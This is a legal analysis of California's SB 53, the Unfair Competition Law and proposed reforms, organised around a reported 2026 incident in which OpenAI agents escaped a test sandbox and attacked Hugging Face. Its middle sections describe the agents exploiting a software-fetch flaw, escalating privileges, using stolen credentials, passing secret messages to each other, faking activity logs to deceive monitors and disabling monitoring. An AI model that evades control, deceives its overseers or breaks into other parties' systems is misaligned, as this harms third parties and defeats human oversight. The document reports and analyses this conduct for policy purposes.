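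- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

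These thresholds are high. If an agent escaped from a test and did $200 million of damage to other companies' computers without injuring anyone, its developer would normally have to report the incident only if the deception provision applied. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Newsom's expert advisers have since recommended wider incident reporting, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026).

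The developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority might be the police or another public safety agency instead of Cal OES.

The report to Cal OES can be brief. The form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more. The developer does not have to attach logs or explain the cause, so the report may alert the state to a problem but give investigators little information about it.

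The reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may not have to report until long after the incident occurred. The duty to report also depends on the developer's own judgment that an incident qualifies. Reports from the public are unlikely to make up for late or missing reports from developers, because outsiders rarely know what happened during a test.

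### False statements and whistleblowers

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are carrying out and complying with their frameworks. As worded, the ban could apply to a blog post or an executive's testimony, because it is not limited to the documents that SB 53 requires. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

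Outsiders often can't tell whether such a statement is true, which is one reason the law also protects whistleblowers. It mainly protects "covered employees", meaning those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract or policy to silence them, for disclosing information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

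The developer must tell covered employees about these rights. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported monthly on the investigation, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The statute requires the internal channel only of large developers, although *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a law-firm alert in National Law Review, lists it as a duty of all frontier developers.

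An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Suppose a safety engineer tells the attorney general that her employer skipped a required test, and the company fires her a month later. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award her attorney's fees if she wins.

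Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility. One amendment removed contractors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects employees outside safety roles who report legal violations to the government. A sales engineer could rely on it if she told the attorney general that her company had broken SB 53, but it might not protect her if she reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law. SB 53 would protect a colleague on the safety team who made the same report.

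### Who can see the reports

The public cannot obtain incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use or covered employees' reports through the California Public Records Act. Cal OES must limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Before sharing incident or employee reports with other parts of government, Cal OES and the attorney general must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity.

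There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. An incident report might describe a flaw that attackers could still use, and companies may write more frankly if competitors won't read the report. But secrecy also prevents customers and researchers from checking whether a developer reported an incident they learned about elsewhere. The exemption does not stop the developer from publishing its own report.

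From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and governor a yearly report that anonymizes and combines information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar report on disclosures by covered employees. Brookings estimates that the law covers only about five to eight companies, so these reports may have to omit a lot of detail to keep the companies anonymous. A date and a short description could be enough to identify a single incident.

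### Penalties and enforcement

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. The legislature reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million late in the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

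For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer could owe more if a court found several violations, but the statute has no rule for counting them. Releasing a model without a promised safeguard might count as one violation or as one for each day the model stayed on the market.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. According to National Law Review, the law creates no private right of action for noncompliance, so a customer, a competitor or the victim of an AI break-in cannot use it to sue over a missing transparency report. Whistleblowers can bring their own lawsuits separately. The penalty section also does not authorize injunctions, so the attorney general would need another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law, to seek an order changing how a developer tests its models.

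SB 53 overrides new local rules on catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not now pass an ordinance requiring frontier developers to test whether their models can help make biological weapons. The city could still apply its ordinary building and fire codes to the developers' offices.

### Equivalent federal reporting rules

Cal OES can let developers report incidents under a federal system instead of California's by adopting a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal text does not have to require reports to California.

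A developer that wants to use the federal system declares its intent to Cal OES. California then treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules to the extent it meets the federal standard. Failing to meet that standard violates SB 53. Because Cal OES can designate federal guidance, a large developer that chose this route could face California penalties for not following guidance that is not otherwise binding. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions for designation.

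This would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice, but if a developer reported only to the federal government, Cal OES might have nothing to review or include in its yearly report. The arrangement covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to produce their frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk, and the whistleblower rules would still apply. SB 53 has a separate exception where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

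### Compliance in 2026

Companies published frameworks voluntarily before California required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. SB 53 made the policies of companies above its thresholds enforceable.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated more complete frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It also said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. SB 53 does not require numerical thresholds or independent audits, so a framework could lack both and still comply.

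The first prominent allegation of a violation came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5. It was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions such as automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

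The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said these measures were not enough, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards at the high cybersecurity level to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, the company might have violated its duty to follow its own framework.

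OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not rule out that the model had this ability, and that an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

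Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That criticism is fair because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have changed it. OpenAI's explanation in the model's safety report also leaves unclear whether the company was interpreting the framework or modifying it. A material modification would have required a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

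OpenAI's good faith may not excuse a failure to follow its framework, because the statute's good-faith exception covers only false statements. If a court rejected OpenAI's interpretation, the company's sincerity would probably affect the size of the penalty more than whether the court found a violation. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI does not seek SB 53 penalties.

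Most compliance is harder to check than in this dispute, where outsiders could compare a published rule with a published safety report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is largely right about routine checks, because SB 53 does not give Cal OES power to inspect a model or demand test records. But the attorney general can act on a suspicion by using his general subpoena power to demand documents, as he did with OpenAI in September.

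Ziosi (2026) and twelve coauthors, led by Scott Singer, took a more favorable view in *Trust but Verify*, published on November 10 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments commit to more detailed rules. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. One coauthor has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. All three organizations have a stake in the law.

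The Carnegie report is a guide to carrying out the law and does not grade individual companies. It identifies decisions California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident information by urgency. Ziosi and colleagues also say the state needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

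## Did the frontier AI law cover the Hugging Face attack?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. He was right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, which require death, injury or harm on a very large scale. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, is much closer to what the agents did. SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and false statements could also apply, whether or not the attack was reportable.

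### The definitions that require harm

All four definitions concern frontier models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model took part in the attack. Both models probably exceed the law's computing threshold.

The first definition the California Legislature enacted covers access to model weights, but it requires a death or bodily injury, and no account of the attack reports either. Hugging Face stores other organizations' models, but according to published accounts, the agents were searching for test answers or information about the scorer. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems. If those systems held frontier weights, that could meet the definition's access requirement, but not its requirement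 of death or injury.

SB 53's whistleblower rules contain a wider version of this definition, which also counts damage to property and applies to general-purpose models below the computing threshold. However, this version only helps determine which employees have protection, so a developer does not have to tell Cal OES about an incident that fits only the wider version.

Developers must also report a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". SB 53 does not define loss of control, but agents that left their sandbox and spent days attacking another company would fit any ordinary meaning of the phrase. The attack falls outside this category only because it caused no death or injury. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that late amendments narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, so an earlier draft may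 have covered the attack. Critics said at the time that the last-minute changes left loopholes, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

The definition with the highest threshold is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack involved two of the three kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, because the agents carried out a cyberattack unsupervised and evaded OpenAI's control. Stolen or corrupted data could count as property damage, since "property" includes intangible property, but nothing published suggests losses anywhere near $1 billion. The state probably could not add together the losses from the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI disclosed, because the threshold applies to each incident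 separately.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of casualties or losses on a particular scale, so the risk has not materialized until casualties or losses on that scale occur. One could argue that any harm counts once the risk starts to materialize, even if the damage turns out to be small, but that reading is strained.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The fourth definition does not require anyone to suffer harm. It has four elements, besides the involvement of a frontier model:

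- the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer"
- it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"
- the manner in which it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

There is good evidence of deception. Mission Local, citing METR's report, says the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. In his complaint, quoted by the Associated Press, the attorney general accuses OpenAI more broadly of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior".

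The purpose of the deception is harder to establish. If an agent faked a log entry to make the scorer accept a wrong answer, it was cheating on a test, and a scorer may not count as a control or a form of monitoring. Faking the entry to hide a break-in from OpenAI's staff would meet this element. One false entry could serve both purposes. The escape itself defeated a control, but not necessarily through deception. According to KQED, the agents exploited a flaw in the service that fetched software for the test machines, gained higher privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. A court would want evidence linking the faked logs or hidden messages to OpenAI's failure to contain or notice the agents.

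SB 53's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED reports. KQED says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion appears only in the definition of deception and covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the use of deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. For example, if researchers told a model to hide its actions from a monitoring system to find out whether the system would catch it, the developer would not have to report that the model did so. OpenAI's test, in contrast, was designed to measure how well models could hack. OpenAI wanted the models to attack the test machines, and nothing published suggests that it wanted them to deceive the company.

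OpenAI could reply that all the deception took place during an evaluation, and that a test which rewards agents for defeating security will lead them to try to defeat the tester's security too. This argument is reasonable but weaker than the opposing one. "Designed to elicit" refers to the test's purpose, which does not include side effects, even predictable ones. OpenAI's reading would also exempt deception during almost any hacking test, where dangerous deception may be most likely to appear. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature described timely incident reports as essential in its findings.

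The last element is probably the state's biggest obstacle. SB 53 does not say what the risk must have increased from, or how a developer should measure the increase. The argument for reporting is that the agents found a previously unknown vulnerability, used stolen credentials and worked together for days without OpenAI stopping them. Agents that did the same to a hospital network or an electricity grid could kill people. But OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its public products have, and the agents appear to have been trying to get a better test score. Reasonable people could disagree about how much the incident shows about the chance of a catastrophe.

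In his reported remark, Snow did not say which element he thought was missing. He also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their technical reports, which contain much of the evidence of deception. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the deception definition.

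OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring, and the law might fit that case better than the Hugging Face attack. If the agents did this while doing ordinary work for the company, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to Cal OES. Such reports are exempt from California's public records law, and OpenAI could have filed one voluntarily even if, as Snow said, the attack was below the threshold. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say whether these included Cal OES. If the attack was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, when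 it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, the report was due by August 4. The deadline might have been later if OpenAI learned of the deception only after July 20.

### Other ways OpenAI could have violated SB 53

A large frontier developer must comply with its published framework whether or not a failure leads to a reportable incident. Enforcing this duty is the state's most promising option because it requires neither an injury nor proof of what the agents were trying to do, and the duty has no exclusion for evaluations.

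The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not put in place the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework requires. To prove an SB 53 violation, the attorney general would have to show that the requirement was in force at the time, that it applied to models being tested and that OpenAI did not meet it. If the framework required monitoring only for released products, for example, failing to monitor a research model in July would not have violated it. SB 53 requires frameworks to address risks from "internal use", but it does not specify whether running a model in a test counts.

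SB 53's ban on false statements might also apply. According to CBS News, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight, despite signs that agents had escaped the test environment. The ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's framework, so a general remark about taking security seriously would probably not violate it, but a false claim that OpenAI was doing all the monitoring in its framework could.

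The timing of the statement also matters. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it does not cover anything OpenAI said before then. For later statements, OpenAI could rely on the good-faith exception, another late amendment. An assurance given in April might have been an honest mistake, but the same assurance would be harder to defend in late June, after the first warning signs.

Bonta has not claimed SB 53 penalties in his lawsuit, and he has not publicly said why. His office may want more evidence of what the framework required and what OpenAI's staff did. It may also have decided that SB 53's penalties were less useful than the court orders it could get under other laws. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

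### Would the vetoed bill have covered the attack?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," he told Mission Local. CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance* lists SB 1047's main requirements as safety protocols, risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with substantial fines for noncompliance.

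| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents to report | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of "critical harm", such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls | The four kinds of critical safety incident |
| Deadline and recipient | 72 hours, to the attorney general | 15 days, to Cal OES |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | The developer's own framework |
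| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None required |
| Maximum penalty | For the most serious first violations, 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million per violation |

"Critical harm" in SB 1047 meant events such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An incident could be reportable even if no such harm occurred, and the bill did not require proof of deception.

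Wiener's claim is therefore plausible. The agents acted without a user's request, and OpenAI's controls failed badly. The case for reporting would have been stronger under SB 1047 but not certain, because OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. It could now make a similar argument about catastrophic risk under SB 53.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have received a report within 72 hours of the attack's discovery, after the attack was over. Preventing the attack would have depended on the bill's other provisions. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was insecure or that nobody was acting on warnings. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill would have let California start on mandatory audits and measures to prevent loss-of-control incidents. The ability to shut down a model would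 have helped less, because OpenAI did not recognize the attack while it was in progress.

Newsom justified the veto by writing that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", KQED reported. He also objected that the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was deployed in a high-risk environment, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Eight of California's members of Congress had asked him to intervene, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

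Waiting had some merit. In 2024, no frontier developer had disclosed an attack like this one, and lawmakers could easily have required the wrong precautions. Newsom also set up a working group to study the subject, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes, and the group's report led to SB 53.

But the Hugging Face attack is a poor example of the problems he described. It involved very capable models, which SB 1047 targeted. Neither model was working in a high-risk setting such as a hospital or power station at the time, so a law limited to those settings would not have covered the attack. The objection about model size also applies to SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, although SB 1047 also required that the computing power cost more than $100 million.

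Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Newsom had already said that the bill "does a little, not enough", in a remark quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation. In July, Wiener defended SB 53 to KQED as "meaningful and impactful", but added that AI was changing fast and the work was not done.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

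On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) called OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, when the bill before the legislature was SB 1047, although Constantin's title suggests that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

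OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for "potential serious incidents", which it defines as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development to prevent models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

The Hugging Face attack would fit this definition, because the agents used stolen credentials to get into the company's servers. Good monitoring might also have alerted OpenAI before the attack ended. But the request, as Engadget quotes it, includes no requirement that developers report what they find to the state. A monitoring duty alone would have left OpenAI to decide whether to disclose the attack.

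The definition would also exclude some incidents, such as an agent defacing a company's website without being able to reach anything confidential. According to Mission Local, Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Whether that incident would count depends on what information the agents could have reached. The proposal has no legal effect unless the legislature adopts it.

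### The auditor laws

SB 813, the September law on voluntary audits, calls its state-designated experts "independent verification organizations". From January 1, 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone from conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Xinhua says a covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

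AB 1405 also requires auditors to be independent. They may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company within the past 12 months. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out these rules.

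OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

Neither law would have required an audit of OpenAI before the attack, because audits are still voluntary for developers. The laws also might not have made the later investigation more thorough. OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research study only a limited period. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, according to Mission Local. Under AB 1405, a registered auditor's report must describe the audit's scope and objectives, which would help readers notice such limits. But an investigation of how agents behaved may not count as a covered audit, because its purpose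 is not to check compliance with state law.

### The executive order and the November recommendations

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on September 18, and it took effect immediately. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) described it as an order to develop safety regulations, but it imposes no duties on AI developers and does not make audits mandatory. It requires the Government Operations Agency to post the criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline, and to complete the initial work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027.

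The order also asked the agency to recommend changes to the law by November 16, in consultation with Cal OES and outside experts. The agency had to consider:

- placing verification organizations inside large developers' labs to conduct periodic audits
- having developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing it regularly
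- widening the definition of critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents.

The governor's office gave the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the new definition should cover, in a release that Random Lengths News published as *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline for critical safety incidents, down from 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the legislature adopts a definition that covers the Hugging Face attack, as the order intended, a developer in OpenAI's position would have to report such an attack to the state. The report also proposes extending SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who might know about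 incidents that a company has not recognized or reported.

Other recommendations address prevention. The state would set minimum safety standards, and licensed verification organizations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Such testing could have revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's sandbox before July. But the testers would need to be independent enough to report bad news. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The report suggests considering whether state officials should assign auditors to developers.

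The state could also order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure needed to remove the threat. This power would probably not have stopped the July attack, because the state could not have ordered a shutdown without knowing that the model was out of control. It could help if a developer discovered an ongoing attack and refused to act.

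The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. Changing the law sooner would require an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

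## How does the Unfair Competition Law apply to AI testing and safety claims?

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers almost any kind of business practice, so the state can use it against an AI developer even where SB 53 does not apply. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI cites both "deficient safety procedures" and "misleading statements to consumers and the public", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

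Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code defines unfair competition to include any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999) that these are three independent tests. A practice can be unfair without breaking another law, or fraudulent without being unfair. The state needs to succeed on only one test, and a single act can be enough.

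### Why the state need not prove a loss

A private plaintiff can sue under the UCL only if the practice injured them and caused them to lose money or property. Voters added this requirement in 2004 through Proposition 64, after some lawyers used the law to demand settlements from small businesses without representing anyone harmed. The requirement does not apply to the attorney general or local prosecutors, who sue on the public's behalf to stop and deter bad practices, so Bonta does not need to find a ChatGPT subscriber who read a safety claim, believed it and lost money.

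Four advocacy groups filed a private suit a few days before Bonta sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written with Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants. It cites incidents beyond the Hugging Face attack, such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police, and asks only for an injunction. A private suit is harder to bring because the groups will have to show that they lost money or property themselves. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, but that spending on the lawsuit itself does not count.

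The UCL also generally does not require intent, so in a case about AI agents, the state does not always have to identify a person who wanted the harm to happen. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that a judge decides UCL claims without a jury, even when the state seeks civil penalties.

### Unlawful practices

Under the "unlawful" test, a violation of another law is also a violation of the UCL, even if the other law does not give the plaintiff a right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), for example, bank customers could base a UCL claim on a federal law about disclosing account terms, even though Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue under it.

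The state has to prove every element of the law it borrows, including knowledge if the statute prohibits only knowing access to a computer. IBTimes UK reports an allegation that OpenAI allowed its agents to access other organizations' systems without authorization. This suggests a claim based on computer-intrusion law, but the article does not name a statute.

The state could also base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53. Failing to carry out monitoring that its published framework required could be an unlawful business practice by OpenAI. Under the UCL, a court could then order OpenAI to follow the framework, a remedy that SB 53's penalty section does not include. OpenAI might argue that the legislature meant SB 53's own penalties to be the only consequence, but UCL remedies add to those in other laws unless a statute expressly says otherwise, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws.

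California's false advertising law, section 17500 of the same code, bans untrue or misleading statements made to sell goods or services if the business knew or should have known they were misleading. The UCL's definition of unfair competition includes violations of this law. The state could also base a UCL claim on the public nuisance statutes, although it has made public nuisance a separate claim against OpenAI.

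### Unfair practices

The "unfair" test can apply to conduct that no other law prohibits, and California courts disagree about what "unfair" means. In *Cel-Tech*, a cellular company sold telephones below cost to attract subscribers to its phone service. Independent telephone sellers, which had no phone service to make up for losses on telephones, sued. The California Supreme Court thought the older definitions of "unfair" too vague to guide businesses. It held that, in a suit between competitors, an unfair practice must threaten a violation of antitrust law, go against the policy or spirit of that law, or otherwise significantly threaten or harm competition.

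The court expressly limited that definition to disputes between competitors. Lower courts have since used three different tests in consumer cases, and in *Nationwide Biweekly* the Supreme Court acknowledged the disagreement without resolving it. The state is not OpenAI's competitor, so a judge will probably choose among the consumer tests:

- **Balancing:** does the harm to victims outweigh the usefulness of the conduct?
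- **Policy:** does the practice violate a public policy found in a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation?
- **Avoidable injury:** is there a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh?

Under the balancing test, OpenAI has a good argument that its work was useful, because developers need to know whether a model can break into computers before releasing it. CBS News quotes Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, calling the attack "very weird and unprecedented", which could help OpenAI argue that it had no reason to expect anything so serious.

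But the state can compare the test OpenAI ran with the same test in a better sandbox, monitored by people ready to stop it, so it does not have to show that OpenAI should have stopped testing. On that comparison, the benefits of OpenAI's choice are mainly the time and money it saved, and the possible harm is much larger. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* quotes Bonta as saying that the models endanger "anything connected to the internet". That is too broad if it means every connected device faces the same risk, but the organizations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered had no say in the test and gained nothing from it.

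The state would need evidence that better precautions were available and practical in July. OpenAI's later promises of more isolated sandboxes and stronger monitoring suggest they were. But California's evidence rules generally bar a party from using repairs made after an accident to prove earlier negligence, and OpenAI may try to extend that principle to its new safeguards. Warnings OpenAI received before July would be safer evidence for the state.

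Under the policy test, the state could argue that careless testing undermines the policy of computer-crime laws, which protect systems from unauthorized access, even if nobody at OpenAI knowingly broke into a computer. OpenAI could answer that the legislature deliberately limited those laws to knowing conduct, and that a court should not remove the limit by calling the conduct unfair. This objection is serious, and the state might do better to rely on SB 53's stated aim of managing catastrophic risk during development.

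The avoidable-injury test comes from federal consumer law. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission use a similar test against a hotel company with poor cybersecurity, after hackers stole payment information from hundreds of thousands of guests. The court rejected the argument that the hackers' crimes automatically excused the company. California could argue that OpenAI has less of an excuse because the attackers were its own agents. But Wyndham's guests were clearly consumers, while Hugging Face and the operators of other affected websites were mostly outside OpenAI's business.

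### Fraudulent practices

Ordinary fraud requires a knowingly false statement that someone relied on. The UCL's "fraudulent" test is easier to meet because the statement only has to be likely to deceive members of the public. Courts normally consider how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand the statement. Even a literally true statement can be misleading. For example, a developer might say that it monitors every test when its software records each one but nobody reads the alerts.

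OpenAI could not defend its statements simply by showing that they appeared outside advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California resident alleged that Nike had misled the public about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike had defended its record in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. It argued that these statements were part of a public debate and had full constitutional protection.

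The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, which the state can prohibit if it is false or misleading. The court considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content. Nike was a business addressing buyers and people likely to influence them, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. The court also noted that Nike could readily check whether those claims were true. It did not decide whether Nike had misled anyone. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the constitutional question, and the parties settled.

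*Kasky* helps the state because OpenAI, like Nike, knows far more about its own operations than its customers do. OpenAI can argue that a technical paper about a research model is less closely tied to sales than a letter about how a company makes its shoes. A court might accept this argument for a scientific article that does not promote a product, but would be less likely to accept it for a company blog post that describes safeguards to reassure customers, or for a safety report published with a new model.

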